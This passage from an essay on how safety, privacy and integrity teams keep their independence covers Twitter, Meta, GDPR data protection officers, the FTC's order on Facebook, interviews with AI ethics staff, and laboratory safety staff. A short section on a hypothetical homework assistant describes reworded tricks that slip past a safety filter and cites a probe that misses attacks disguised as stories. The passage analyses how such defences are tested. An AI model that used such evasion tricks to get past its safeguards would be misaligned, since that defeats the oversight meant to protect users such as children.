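Elon Musk bought Twitter on 27 October 2022 and replaced everyone whose backing its safety staff had relied on. At first he publicly supported Yoel Roth, the head of trust and safety, whose team was removing a wave of racist posts. Musk laid off about half the company on 4 November, but Roth said the layoffs affected only about 15% of his organisation. The team was useful to Musk because he needed to reassure advertisers.

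Roth's influence did not extend to a product that Musk wanted quickly. Musk planned to charge $8 a month for the blue tick, which until then had marked accounts whose identity Twitter had checked. Platformer reported that trust and safety staff wrote a seven-page warning that people would pay to impersonate companies, politicians and election officials. Musk launched the paid tick anyway on 9 November. Within two days an account with a blue tick was posing as the drug company Eli Lilly and announcing free insulin, and Twitter suspended sales. Roth resigned on 10 November. He later wrote that a company has little need for a trust and safety department if its owner sets the rules by edict.

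Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, used its legal powers to make X, formerly Twitter, disclose its staffing, and published the figures in January 2024.

| Staff | Before the purchase | End of May 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and safety engineers | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| Moderators employed by the company | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Moderators employed by contractors | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |
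| All trust and safety staff | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |

Musk cut the engineers most severely and the contractors who review individual posts least. When moderators leave, complaints visibly pile up, but a filter keeps running for a while after the engineer who built it leaves. It gradually becomes less effective because spammers and abusers change their methods and nobody updates it. X also told the regulator that it was responding 20% more slowly to reports of hateful posts and 75% more slowly to reports of hateful direct messages.

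The 80% cut to trust and safety engineers doesn't prove that Musk singled out safety. He told the BBC in April 2023 that he had reduced the whole workforce from just under 8,000 to about 1,500, which is also a cut of roughly 80%. The trust and safety department as a whole lost a smaller share of its staff than the company did. But its engineers were cut at about the same rate as everyone else, so there was no longer any sign that their work had special protection.

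Birdwatch, a safety tool Twitter had been testing, flourished under Musk. It lets users attach corrections to misleading posts and favours notes that people who usually disagree with each other both find helpful. Musk renamed it Community Notes and expanded it worldwide. He disliked professional moderators deciding what was true, so a tool that gave the job to users suited him, and it needed few staff. The European Union's Digital Services Act also still applied after the change of owner. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because the paid tick misled users about which accounts were genuine. Twitter's own staff had warned of a similar problem three years earlier.

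### Meta's reversal in January 2025

Meta changed direction without a change of owner. On 7 January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that the company would end its fact-checking programme in the US and adopt notes written by users, as X had. It would also loosen its rules on hateful speech, use automatic filters mainly for the most serious violations, and recommend more political content. Kaplan, who had vetted Civic Integrity's proposals, had just become Meta's head of global affairs and explained the new policy to the public. The New York Times reported that about a dozen people had prepared the changes in six weeks and that the announcement surprised even staff on Meta's policy and integrity teams.

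Zuckerberg argued that the old systems had made too many mistakes and censored too much. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) offers some support for this. It found that reactions to news on Facebook fell by 78% in those years while reactions to other pages rose. Low-quality publishers lost the most, but a policy meant to reduce harmful politics had also hidden a lot of ordinary journalism. After the 2025 change, reactions to news recovered, and those to low-quality sources grew especially fast. An integrity team with control of the formula could have tried to bring back the reliable publishers without the low-quality ones.

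### What the courts have brought out

Lawsuits over harm to young people have since made more of Meta's internal disputes public. In a filing that a federal court in California released in November 2025, school districts and other plaintiffs describe a proposal to make teenagers' Instagram accounts private by default, so that adult strangers could not easily contact them. According to the plaintiffs, Meta's researchers recommended this in 2019. The company asked its growth team to study the effect, and by 2020 that team had estimated that Instagram would lose 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year. The plaintiffs allege that the policy, legal, communications, privacy and well-being staff all supported the change, but that Meta did not make it that year.

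In 2021, Meta made new accounts private by default for users under 16, and in 2024 it extended the setting to all teenagers. The company says the plaintiffs rely on misleading quotations and that it has worked for years to protect young people. The plaintiffs chose which evidence to include in their filing, but the order of events resembles what happened to downstream MSI. Safety staff proposed a change, another team estimated the lost growth, and Meta made the change later, when outside pressure had increased.

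The default setting matters because few people change it. Instagram's Project Daisy hid the number of likes on posts so that people would feel less pressure to compare themselves with others. A 2021 Meta document, quoted by Massachusetts in its lawsuit, found that only 0.72% of people hid the counts when they had to opt in, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default. Meta made hiding them optional. The Shorenstein Center's *Democracy and Internet Governance Initiative (DIGI)* describes this as a way to be seen to act while preserving commercial goals. But executives had a better excuse here than with private accounts, because an internal study found that hiding likes reduced negative comparison by only 2% and had no measurable effect on general well-being.

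In March 2026, juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles found against Meta in separate cases about young users, and the New Mexico jury set penalties of $375 million. Meta said it would appeal. Verdicts like these can change how a company weighs safety proposals, because its lawyers can now estimate the cost of rejecting one, just as the growth team estimates the cost of accepting it. They also give executives a reason to discourage staff from writing down their findings.

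### A profession after the cuts

Trust and safety remains a large profession despite the layoffs. Its professional association estimates that more than 100,000 people work in it worldwide, according to *Content Moderation Futures* (2025), which draws on workshops with practitioners. Companies most often create these teams in a crisis, sometimes with founding members who have no relevant experience. The workshop participants largely agreed on what good moderation requires, including consistency and attention to context. *Content Moderation Futures* argues that companies fail to provide it because they pursue growth and chronically underinvest. The participants' complaint that they know what to change but lack the power to change it closely matches the Facebook papers, though people who took part in such a study may be more frustrated than those who did not.

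Former Facebook employees founded the Integrity Institute, which helped produce the workshop paper by Cunningham and colleagues. The workshop's participants generally believed that many measures of quality make users more likely to stay in the long run, even when engagement falls at first. A safety researcher whose proposal has just failed a two-week test can cite this belief when asking for a longer test.

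## Privacy offices: independence protected by law or by order

Facebook's integrity staff depended only on their executives' goodwill, but a court order has supported its privacy staff since 2020. Privacy staff make sure that a company handles personal data lawfully, and in a large company they usually work under a chief privacy officer. They have existed much longer than AI safety teams and have a similar problem, because they often want a product team to collect less data or launch later. European law protects the jobs of privacy advisers at many companies. In the US, regulators have instead imposed detailed orders on particular companies that broke earlier promises.

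### Two studies that disagree

In 2011 Berkeley professors Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan published *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, the first study in fifteen years of how companies manage privacy. They interviewed chief privacy officers whom their peers had named as industry leaders. For their 2015 book, *Privacy on the Ground*, they extended the research to Germany, France, Spain and the UK. They told the law professor Daniel Solove that they had also interviewed engineers and others at the same companies, as well as regulators. *The Modern Privacy Function*, which they also wrote, puts the total at almost 100.

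The American officers had more influence than the country's weak privacy laws would suggest. They had access to top managers, and they placed staff in the business units where people were designing products. Outside pressure also helped them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law in the US, could punish "unfair or deceptive" practices, and executives wanted somebody who could predict which practices would count. State laws required companies to tell customers when they lost customer data, so a competitor's breach was a good time for a privacy officer to ask for money.

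The privacy officers with the most power worked in Germany and the US, two countries with very different laws. Bamberger and Mulligan found that both had relatively ambiguous regulation, while companies in more rule-bound France and Spain tended towards compliance processes. Hickson's theory offers an explanation. A vague law creates uncertainty that only an expert can deal with, whereas a junior employee can apply a detailed list of rules. But a comparison of five countries can't separate the effect of vague rules from other differences between the countries.

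Ari Waldman, another law professor, came to a much less encouraging conclusion after interviewing engineers and other technologists, lawyers and privacy staff. In *Designing Without Privacy*, Waldman (2017) reports that privacy barely affected design. He accepts that strong privacy officers exist but argues that they can't embed privacy in a company's routines on their own. In *Digging Deeper into Privacy on the Ground*, from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy staff, he recalls engineers telling him that privacy was important but that "other people do privacy."

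His later book, *Industry Unbound* (2021), draws on nearly four years of interviews, surveys and field observation. It describes privacy work that has shrunk to paper trails, checkboxes and reports that outside vendors have partly filled in beforehand. The chapter *Designing Data-Extractive Technologies* argues that companies get even employees who see themselves as privacy advocates to help collect more data.

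A good part of the disagreement probably comes from which people and companies the researchers chose. Suppose 200 companies have a privacy officer, and only 20 can get a product changed. Researchers who ask the profession to name its leaders will find most of the 20, while a researcher who talks to ordinary engineers will mostly meet people from the other 180 companies. Bamberger and Mulligan's method suited their search for good practice, but it can't show how common good practice is. Waldman's engineers aren't a random sample of the industry either.

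Both accounts could be true of the same company. A privacy officer might persuade the board to require the company to delete location data after 30 days, while an engineer who has never heard of the rule builds a feature that keeps the data forever. The officer could then truthfully describe a success even though the engineer truthfully says that other people do privacy. Officers in Germany and the US seem to have been aware of this danger, since they cautioned Mulligan and Bamberger that strategic work has to be balanced with daily operations.

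Apart from differences in sampling, the researchers might also interpret the same officer differently. Many officers win arguments by telling executives that privacy earns customers' trust. Bamberger and Mulligan would see an expert who has learned to be persuasive, while Waldman might see one who has stopped mentioning any kind of privacy that doesn't help sales. Interviews are a poor way to settle this, since both kinds of officer would sound much the same. A record of how often an officer gave advice that would cost the company money, and how often the company followed it, would be more useful, but companies rarely publish one.

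### The data protection officer

German law required many companies to appoint a data protection officer decades before the rest of Europe did. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, extended the post across the EU in 2018. Public bodies must appoint one, and so must companies whose main business involves monitoring people or handling sensitive data, such as health records, on a large scale. The officer advises the organisation, checks whether it follows the law, and deals with the regulator. Article 38 sets out the officer's position:

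- The organisation must involve the officer in good time in every issue that concerns personal data.
- It must provide the resources the officer needs, and access to the data and to the systems that process it.
- Nobody may instruct the officer on how to carry out these tasks.
- The organisation may not dismiss or penalise the officer for performing them.
- The officer reports directly to the highest level of management.
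- The officer may have other duties only if they don't create a conflict of interest.

None of this gives a data protection officer a veto. Suppose an insurer wants to buy data from a fitness app and charge more to customers who have stopped exercising. Its officer tells the directors that this would be unlawful, and they decide to go ahead anyway. The GDPR still requires the insurer to assess the plan's risks in writing and ask for the officer's advice as it does so. If the assessment shows that the risk will stay high despite the safeguards, the insurer must consult the regulator before it starts. If the regulator later investigates, the directors will have to explain why they ignored their own expert, and the regulator can fine the company up to 4% of its worldwide annual revenue for using health data unlawfully.

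The law therefore gives the officer two things that Andrew Harris lacked at Microsoft: a right to reach the top of the company and an outside authority that may take an interest. It offers less protection against quiet retaliation. A company that fires its officer a week after an objection will have trouble in court. Article 38 also forbids leaving the officer out of meetings, but that is harder to prove because the company can blame scheduling.

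### X-FAB Dresden and the second job

Many data protection officers also do another job in the same organisation. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) explained when this becomes a problem in *X-FAB Dresden* (2023). SCL's *CJEU rules on dismissal of a data protection officer under the GDPR* (2023) describes the case of a man who had worked for the German company X-FAB since 1993 and chaired its works council, the elected body that represents employees. In June 2015, X-FAB and other companies in its group also made him their data protection officer. They removed him as data protection officer in December 2017, and he sued. X-FAB argued that nobody could do both jobs independently.

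German law lets a company remove a data protection officer only with just cause, even if the reason has nothing to do with the officer's work. The court held that a country may protect its officers more strongly than the GDPR does, as long as the extra protection doesn't defeat the GDPR's purpose. The protection would defeat that purpose if it kept an officer in the post who could not act independently.

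The court then held that an officer has a conflict of interest if their other duties would make them decide the objectives and methods of processing personal data, because they would then have to check their own decisions. *CJEU Clarifies Rules on Conflict of Interest in Relation to DPO Role*, from the law firm Hunton, notes that courts have to apply this test case by case and consider how the organisation is structured. *Two hats, many clashes*, from the law firm Matheson, gives chief operating officer and chief technology officer as common examples of conflicting posts, and says that Irish and multinational businesses regularly combine them with the privacy post.

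The case went back to Germany's Federal Labour Court, which ruled for X-FAB in June 2023. A works council decides which employee data it will ask for and how it will use them, so its chair can't normally also supervise data protection. A rule meant to protect an officer's independence thus gave the employer grounds to remove him. But he was not removed for giving unwelcome advice, and the dispute took more than five years, so the rule does not give companies an easy way to get rid of a critic.

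If the same test applied to model safety instead of personal data, Jared Kaplan would probably have had to give up either his research role at Anthropic or the post of Responsible Scaling Officer.

### What regulators found

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, checked how well this works. Its *Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024) reports on an investigation by 25 national authorities. Each authority sent a common questionnaire, sometimes with small changes, to a selection of organisations, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB 2023 Coordinated Enforcement Framework on DPOs*.

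The Board called the results encouraging. Most officers said they had the skills they needed, had clear tasks and could act independently, according to A&O Shearman's *European Data Protection Board adopts report on Data Protection Officers* (2024). But almost six years after the GDPR took effect, some organisations were still breaking nearly every rule in Article 38. The authorities found that some officers lacked the money, staff or expertise to do the job, while others had conflicting duties or did not report to top management. They also found that some organisations had never appointed an officer, although the law required it.

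Officers may be somewhat less independent and well funded than the answers suggest. Organisations were answering authorities that can fine them, so they had good reason to describe their officers favourably. An officer who fears a manager might also hesitate to say so on a form the manager may read. But an officer who wanted a larger budget had a reason to complain. A questionnaire can't show whether an officer objected to anything important in the past year and what happened next, which would test independence better than the officer's own opinion.

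### Facebook's second order

American regulators set much more detailed requirements for Facebook because a general promise had already failed. A 2012 settlement with the FTC required the company to run a reasonable privacy programme. The FTC (2019) alleged that Facebook had kept sharing users' data with apps their friends used, even when the users had chosen stricter settings. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a new 20-year order. A federal judge approved the settlement in April 2020.

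FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) made privacy review a compulsory part of every launch:

1. Before it introduces or changes a product, Facebook must assess the privacy risks, the safeguards against them, and whether it tells users enough and, if necessary, gets their consent.
2. Staff record the outcome, for example that they approved the product, approved it on condition that the team adds safeguards, or rejected it.
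3. If the risk is material, as with products for children or products that use health data, staff write a longer statement. It must list any known safeguards that the company decided not to use, with the reason for each.
4. Every quarter, Facebook's compliance officers send a report on these reviews to the chief executive and to an outside assessor. The FTC can ask for a copy.
5. The assessor meets a committee of independent directors every quarter, partly without management in the room.
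6. The chief executive and the compliance officers certify to the FTC each quarter that the programme complies with the order. If they knowingly sign something false, they can face civil and criminal penalties themselves.

The third step is particularly useful to an employee who has lost an argument. If a product team refuses to delete some data after a month, the refusal and its reason go into a document that the assessor will read. An executive who would reject a safeguard in a meeting may be more reluctant to do so with the reason on file. Still, the order does not bar a product from launching after its reviewers reject it. The company has to control material risks, but it also judges whether it has done so.

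The order also protects the head of the privacy programme more strongly than the GDPR protects a data protection officer. One of the compliance officers must be the chief privacy officer for product, and only a majority of the independent directors' privacy committee can remove that person, so Mark Zuckerberg cannot. The personal certification is weaker than it sounds, because the order lets the chief executive rely on summaries and on statements from subordinates. Zuckerberg can honestly certify that he is not aware of a problem if nobody has told him about it.

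The FTC approved the settlement by three votes to two. Commissioner Rohit Chopra voted against it, objecting that it left Facebook's financial incentives unchanged. Facebook earned most of its $55.8 billion revenue in 2018 from advertising that used people's data, and even a compliance officer with a secure job would have to work with colleagues whose success depended on that advertising.

### A place in every launch

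Within a few years the order had given privacy staff a routine role that Facebook's integrity staff never had. Meta's *Privacy Progress Update* says that each month the company, formerly Facebook, reviewed an average of 1,400 products, features and data practices before they shipped. More than 3,000 people worked mainly on privacy, and the company had spent over $8 billion on its privacy programme since 2019. Twice a year, product teams spent an average of six to eight weeks planning their privacy work.

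A group of experts from different departments examined each project and decided what had to change before launch. If the product team disagreed, the dispute went to product and policy leaders and finally to the chief executive. Software checks then confirmed that engineers had made the agreed changes. Meta also placed privacy teams inside its product groups, as the leading privacy officers described by Bamberger and Mulligan had done, and made privacy a core part of engineers' performance reviews.

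*Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reports that engineers could not send an update to billions of users until reviewers had approved it. The chief executive could overrule the reviewers, so they did not have a full veto. But a product manager who wanted to ignore them had to take the dispute to senior management and explain why, and probably wouldn't have done that over a small matter. Because updates needed their approval by default, the reviewers had more influence than their formal powers would suggest.

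### Product teams take back the decision

Early in 2025 Meta began to reverse this. According to The Information's *Meta Curbs Privacy Teams’ Sway Over Product Releases*, as quoted by Social Media Today, privacy teams would have less authority to delay launches, product teams would "have the final say over what privacy risks are acceptable", and Meta would reconsider some past decisions.

According to internal documents that Allyn and Bond obtained for NPR in May, Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments, which cover harm to children and the spread of false or violent content as well as privacy. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team itself confirms before launch that it has met these requirements. People no longer review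 projects by default, but only if a project involves a new kind of risk or the product team asks them to.

Michel Protti, the chief privacy officer for product, told employees in March 2025 that Meta was "empowering product teams" and that automation would simplify decisions. The company said it was automating only low-risk decisions, would keep human experts for "novel and complex issues", and was auditing the automated decisions. This is reasonable up to a point. Many of the 17,000 changes a year must be minor, and experts who review small changes, such as the colour of a button, have less time for larger ones, such as a new camera. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, told NPR that a company that wants both speed and quality will need more AI, though she thought people should still check the systems.

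The documents also showed that Meta was considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people and violent content, which are hard to describe as low-risk. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company doesn't judge them mainly on privacy. He added that some of their past self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". Waldman had found much the same in his fieldwork.

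A questionnaire also depends on what the product team thinks to write. For example, a team adding a list of nearby friends could truthfully answer that the feature collects no new data, because the app already records everyone's location. A human reviewer might ask whether a woman's former partner could use the list to find her. The automated system will flag this risk only if its rules or training cover it, or if someone on the team has mentioned it.

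In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organisation. Most of those dismissed had reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks, according to insiders cited in The Week's *Meta layoffs* (2025). Protti wrote in his memo that moving from "bespoke, manual reviews" to a more consistent and automated process had produced more accurate and reliable results. He added that "we don't need as many roles", according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*. Meta also cut 600 jobs in its AI division the same week, so it did not single out risk staff (Shibu, *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*, 2025). The risk jobs cut were also few compared with the 3,000 people who worked mainly on privacy.

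Job security may not produce independence. Protti announced both the automation and the cuts, even though Zuckerberg can't remove him from his post. He may sincerely believe that the new system is better. If so, his protection worked as intended, because it was never meant to make him disagree with Zuckerberg. But the order protected only the head of the programme, not the reviewers below him, and it doesn't require a person to carry out privacy reviews.

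European users may see less change. Meta announced internally that its European headquarters in Ireland would continue to make decisions about products and data in the EU. Allyn and Bond link this to the EU's Digital Services Act, and the GDPR gives Meta another reason to be cautious. Outside Europe, Meta kept the review that the FTC required but changed who carried it out.

### Have the automated reviews worked?

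In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, Protti (2026) writes that AI usually does the first pass of Meta's risk reviews, while experts check its accuracy and concentrate on the hardest cases. The system fills in forms, compares proposals with privacy laws around the world, and looks for problems while engineers are still writing the code. Meta wants manual work to become "the fallback — not the default". Finding problems early is an advantage, as Microsoft's security staff learned when they moved checks into the design stage.

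Protti promises "dramatically better outcomes" but gives no figures for them, such as how often auditors overturned an automated approval, how many privacy incidents followed launches before and after the change, or how many projects reached a human reviewer. EPIC, a privacy campaign group, argues in *Does Meta Care About User Safety* that AI can't accurately assess risks that depend on how people will use a product. EPIC doesn't compare error rates either.

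Suppose that 1,260 of a month's 1,400 launches are routine and that 25 of these have a serious flaw. Human reviewers would catch 20 of the flaws and the AI system catches 15, so automation lets through five more. The other 140 launches are difficult, and 30 of them have a serious flaw. Reviewers in a hurry catch 20 of these flaws, but if they no longer have to review routine launches, they catch 26. Automation then lets through one flaw fewer overall, and Meta is right. If the company cuts so many reviewers that the rest are as busy as before, they still catch only 20, and five more flaws reach the public every month than without automation. The case for automation therefore depends heavily on what Meta does with the time it saves, and in October 2025 it used at least some of that time to employ fewer people.

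The outside assessor is in the best position to find out whether Meta's new privacy reviews miss more than the old ones did. The FTC's order requires the assessor to test any safeguard that Meta changes during an assessment period and forbids conclusions that rely mainly on management's word. But the assessor reports to the FTC and Meta's directors, and the order does not require publication of the findings, so Meta's employees and users may never learn them.

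The FTC has tried to give the assessor much more power. In May 2023 it accused Meta of breaking the 2019 order and proposed barring the company from launching anything new until the assessor confirmed in writing that its privacy programme had no material gaps. This would have given someone outside the company something close to a veto. According to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*, Meta's lawyer told a federal judge in late 2026 that only the judge's court, not the FTC, has jurisdiction over the settlement.

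A state lawsuit has meanwhile made privacy failures far more expensive. In October 2026 a judge ordered Meta to pay New Mexico $25 billion after a jury found that the company had deceived users about privacy on Facebook, as SecurityWeek's *Meta Ordered to Pay New Mexico $25 Billion for Deceiving Users* (2026) reports. The award, five times the FTC's penalty, doesn't show whether the automated reviews work, but Bamberger and Mulligan's officers would have seen it as a chance to ask for more staff.

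## Does being useful make a safety team less independent?

Few AI safety teams have the protection of a court order or a rule against dismissal, so they depend even more than privacy staff on colleagues wanting their help. Giving that help could gradually make a team less independent without anyone intending it. It could also keep the team well informed and make product staff more willing to listen. AI companies publish too little about their internal disputes for outsiders to measure either effect. But researchers have interviewed AI ethics staff, and laboratories and banks have much longer experience with employees whose job is to watch for risks.

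### How usefulness could erode independence

A hypothetical safety team works on a homework assistant for children and has time for one more project before the summer. The product team has been asking for weeks for a filter that stops the assistant from swearing, and nobody has asked whether lonely children are talking to it until two in the morning. If the safety team builds the filter, it will earn gratitude and perhaps another position. It won't have hidden any findings about late-night use, because it won't have looked for them. But it could make the same sensible choice every quarter and never study these children.

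The team then has to check its own filter for the launch review. It trained the filter on 40 known tricks for making the assistant swear, and the filter blocks 95% of reworded versions of those tricks. A tester who had never seen the list might invent new tricks and find that the filter blocks only 60%. The builders can miss this without being dishonest, because they will probably overlook the same things when they test the filter as when they built it. They also have little reason to keep looking, since a bad result would delay the launch and embarrass them. Some builders do report bad results. Google DeepMind's researchers, for instance, reported that their chosen probe missed 42% of attacks disguised as stories.

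Suppose the product budget pays for two of the safety team's five testers. In September the team reports something unwelcome, and in November the product lead says next year's money has to go to engineers. The lead may be telling the truth, and the safety team can't prove otherwise, but it will remember the order of events when it writes its next report. A product team can restrict access even less noticeably, for example by giving testers an outdated version of the assistant or taking a week to answer their questions.

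A team may also save its objections so as to stay welcome. The trusted adviser whom Neel Nanda recommends at Google DeepMind loses some trust with each alarm that turns out to be false. Let p be the chance that a launch has a serious fault, H the harm that an objection would prevent, D the cost of the delay, and L the influence the team loses if it delays a launch that turns out to be fine. Assume that leaders accept the objection. Someone who cared only about this launch would object whenever pH is greater than D. The team also risks losing influence, at an expected cost of (1 − p)L, so it objects only when

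p > (D + L) / (H + L).

If H is 100, D is 10 and the team has no influence to lose, it objects to any launch with more than a 10% chance of a serious fault. If L is 20, it objects only when the chance exceeds 25%. It then lets through launches with a chance between 10% and 25%, although each deserved an objection on its merits. This may still be right if the influence the team keeps lets it prevent something worse next year. But a team can always tell itself that, and it may never find a launch bad enough to justify risking its influence.

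### The case for staying close

A distant team is also at a disadvantage, because it often doesn't know what to object to. An engineer who repairs the homework assistant's filter every week might hear over lunch that the product team wants the assistant to remember children's conversations for a year. She can ask for a one-month limit while the memory feature is still being designed. A reviewer in another building would read about the feature in the launch documents, after it was finished. The product lead has also seen the engineer approve eleven features and fix two, and so knows that she doesn't object to everything.

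In the formula, closeness lowers D, because changing a plan takes less work than changing finished software. If D falls from 10 to 2 while L stays at 20, the team objects when the chance of a serious fault reaches 18% instead of 25%. But a team with more goodwill also has more to lose, and if its friendships with product staff raise L to 40, that threshold rises to 30%. The numbers are invented, and the formula can't show which effect is usually larger, but it suggests that a company should try to lower L while keeping the safety team close to product staff.

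### What AI ethics staff could change

*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) reports interviews with 26 people who had worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies, five that mainly served other businesses and three that ran social media. The interviewees were mostly engineers, product managers and researchers in the US. Their work included measuring harm from AI products, advising on fixes and attacking systems to find weaknesses. The interviews took place between February and July 2023, when many companies were hurrying to add generative AI to their products.

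Most of the interviewees had a lot of control over what they measured but little over what their companies did with the results. One team put a fairness measure into the system its company used for A/B tests, where every engineer could see it, but couldn't make anyone act on it. Another interviewee joined a major launch three months before release and was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best," even though that company already had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures.

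Regulation was the argument most likely to change a product. One interviewee recommended letting lawyers settle disputes, because one lawyer who says the law requires something can override any number of unhappy executives. Some companies had set up entire teams to document their models or make ad delivery fairer, because a law required it or soon might.

Ethics staff also succeeded when they could describe a harm as a fault in the product. A language model that produces insults or made-up facts will lose customers, so a product manager has a reason to fix it. Some interviewees used this language to avoid a debate about values, while others thought an ethical product and a good product were much the same.

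Crises temporarily gave safety teams more power. During an election or after bad publicity, product teams accepted changes they would normally have resisted. Some of these changes lasted. For example, one engineer's method for telling apart kinds of sensitive content during high-risk periods led to a broader, permanent project.

Companies rarely acted on concerns that fitted none of these arguments. A manager who worked on fairness said that if there was no legal risk in the near future and a fix would clearly hurt the product, "there's just virtually no way to get that work on the road today". An engineer wanted to promote better local content to encourage civic engagement, but the product team objected that such a small amount of content would not help it meet its main goals. Another interviewee's team stopped working on ways to explain AI decisions to users when it moved to legal compliance.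 The interviewee thought the team was now doing right by the company and its lawyers, but not by the people who would use the products.

Most of the homework team's problems appear in these accounts. Several interviewees chose to work on popular products, easy fixes and crises because success there would win their team support. Staff also narrowed their requests before a product team had refused anything, as Ahlawat and colleagues found. In one case product teams would not give testers access to the version customers used, so the testers had to write their own programs to collect its answers.

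One dispute shows how hard it is to judge a compromise from outside. An ethics team wanted a new generative AI product to block certain sensitive requests, but the product team refused because it considered answering them an exciting feature that would be easy to sell. They agreed to keep the feature and set stricter limits on the rest of the product. This was a good result for the ethics team if the rest of the product was nearly as dangerous as the feature, but if most of the danger was in the feature, the team won many small concessions and failed to get the most important one.

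Many interviewees thought that product managers should make the final decision. One was frustrated that product teams compromised on ethics to move faster, but still said that product managers should decide, since a model also has to help users and not cost too much. This view is reasonable, and the same person might hold it at a company where safety staff had a veto. But it is also a comfortable view for someone who has no choice, and we can't tell from an interview whether that is why they hold it.

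These teams had little power to begin with, so usefulness may not have been what weakened them. An ethics specialist who refused to talk about product quality would probably have achieved even less. At some companies, being useful even led to a mandate. Staff first offered optional reviews and had to persuade people to take part, and leaders later made the reviews compulsory.

### When leaders don't help

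*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) traces many of the same difficulties to a lack of support from leaders. It draws on 25 interviews, mostly with current and former ethics staff at technology companies. Product staff were usually friendly, but their superiors judged them on launches and on measures such as revenue or monthly users. One former ethics worker said that sometimes no vice-president would support the team if it might get in the way of a launch.

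Without that support, ethics staff relied on tact. One tried not to contact engineers too often, and another rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" and told product teams that she was there to help them make a better product. When they needed less biased training data, they sometimes had to ask the product team to pay for it from its project budget. Frequent reorganisations then broke up the relationships they had built, and one intern had three bosses in three months.

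Objecting could also be risky for the objector. One interviewee said it was risky to argue loudly for slowing a product down because the company's process made no room for it. Another had started a company's work on AI ethics but left because he expected to be the one who discovered a serious problem just before a launch and had nobody to protect him if he reported it. Interviewees said that women of colour and others from marginalised groups often felt this pressure more strongly.

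An ethics team can also be so weak that its independence hardly matters. Ali and colleagues asked ten product managers they knew at large technology companies about such teams. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their own company. At another large company, academics had repeatedly criticised one director's part of the business for racial bias in its algorithms. He said he had never needed to consult the company's fairness team because the company was well managed.

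Neither set of interviews can show how common these problems are. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or advice from their employers' lawyers. Those who agreed may have been unusually frustrated, or the most frustrated may have been too afraid to talk. Both studies also relied mainly on ethics staff for accounts of disputes with product teams.

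The interviews also predate the EU and Californian rules on frontier AI and the incidents of 2026. If regulation was safety staff's best argument in 2023, they should now be able to win more disputes about the dangers those rules cover. But the rules focus on the most serious risks, so they would do little to help the engineer who wanted better local content.

### Laboratory safety staff who took out the waste

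Safety staff in university laboratories have a similar job. In *To Hive or to Hold?*, Huising (2015) studied two groups at an American research university over two years. Health physicists dealt with radioactive materials, and biosafety officers dealt with viruses, toxins and other biological materials. Both groups had legal backing, similar qualifications and control over who could use dangerous materials. Because 71 laboratories dealt with both groups, Huising could compare how the same researchers treated each.

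The biosafety officers concentrated on expert work. They read journals, assessed research plans and inspected each laboratory once a year, while contractors, other university staff and the laboratories dealt with the waste and the equipment. They hoped the scientists would see them as equals, and one was so keen to greet a famous professor that he ran across a street and was almost hit by a car.

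The radiation staff did both expert and menial work. They visited at least every two weeks to wipe floors and sinks for samples, check for contamination, deliver supplies and take away waste. They also did favours that had nothing to do with radiation. When a demanding professor had to move into a smaller laboratory, they lent him their own laboratory and carried his refrigerators. He told them things about his colleagues and other departments that they could not have learned from an inspection.

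This made them familiar, but hardly popular. A professor introduced one of them to his laboratory as Mike, who was there "to tell you about some bullshit". Yet researchers obeyed the radiation staff more willingly than the biosafety officers. Both groups told laboratories to keep their doors closed, and researchers hated the rule because they were always carrying things in and out. The radiation staff listened to the complaints, sympathised, repeated the rule and came back the next day to check. The biosafety officers mentioned the rule at annual inspections. Researchers eventually complained to managers, who discovered that no law required closed doors in laboratories with biological materials, and the university changed the policy and replaced the signs.

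Huising recorded seven complaints about the radiation staff's rules and advice, and the staff settled all seven inside the laboratories. Of 13 complaints about the biosafety officers, 11 reached managers. Managers then made the officers write down their procedures and moved much of the officers' work to academic departments. The managers gave the disposal of biological needles to the radiation staff, who accepted it in return for more money and people.

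The menial work also brought useful warnings. A health physicist with 40 years' experience said he paid closer attention to tense laboratories, because people about to publish or make a discovery were more likely to have accidents. The biosafety officers knew the published science well, but one of them gave a student the wrong answer about throwing away a needle contaminated with both blood and radioactive material. An AI safety team that repairs a product team's broken tests or reads its users' complaints might learn about trouble in the same way.

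These results are good evidence that a team can be helpful and still enforce an unpopular rule. They are weaker evidence about safety, because Huising compared complaints and control over work, not accidents. A laboratory may stop complaining because its inspector has become lenient. One health physicist said that if you find a coffee cup in a laboratory's bin, "you don't take it too far". That may be good judgement about a small risk, or it may be how people start to overlook larger ones. The radiation staff also had a licence system behind them, so researchers knew that the staff could cause them serious trouble. Most AI safety teams would have to rely on friendliness without that backing.

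### Risk managers in banks

Banks are a harder test because their risk managers restrain the people who earn the company's money. In *How experts gain influence*, Mikes, Hall and Millo (2013) compared risk managers at two British banks, which they call Saxon and Anglo. Both groups had the same formal influence, but Saxon's risk managers took part in critical work throughout the bank, while Anglo's went largely unnoticed outside their specialities.

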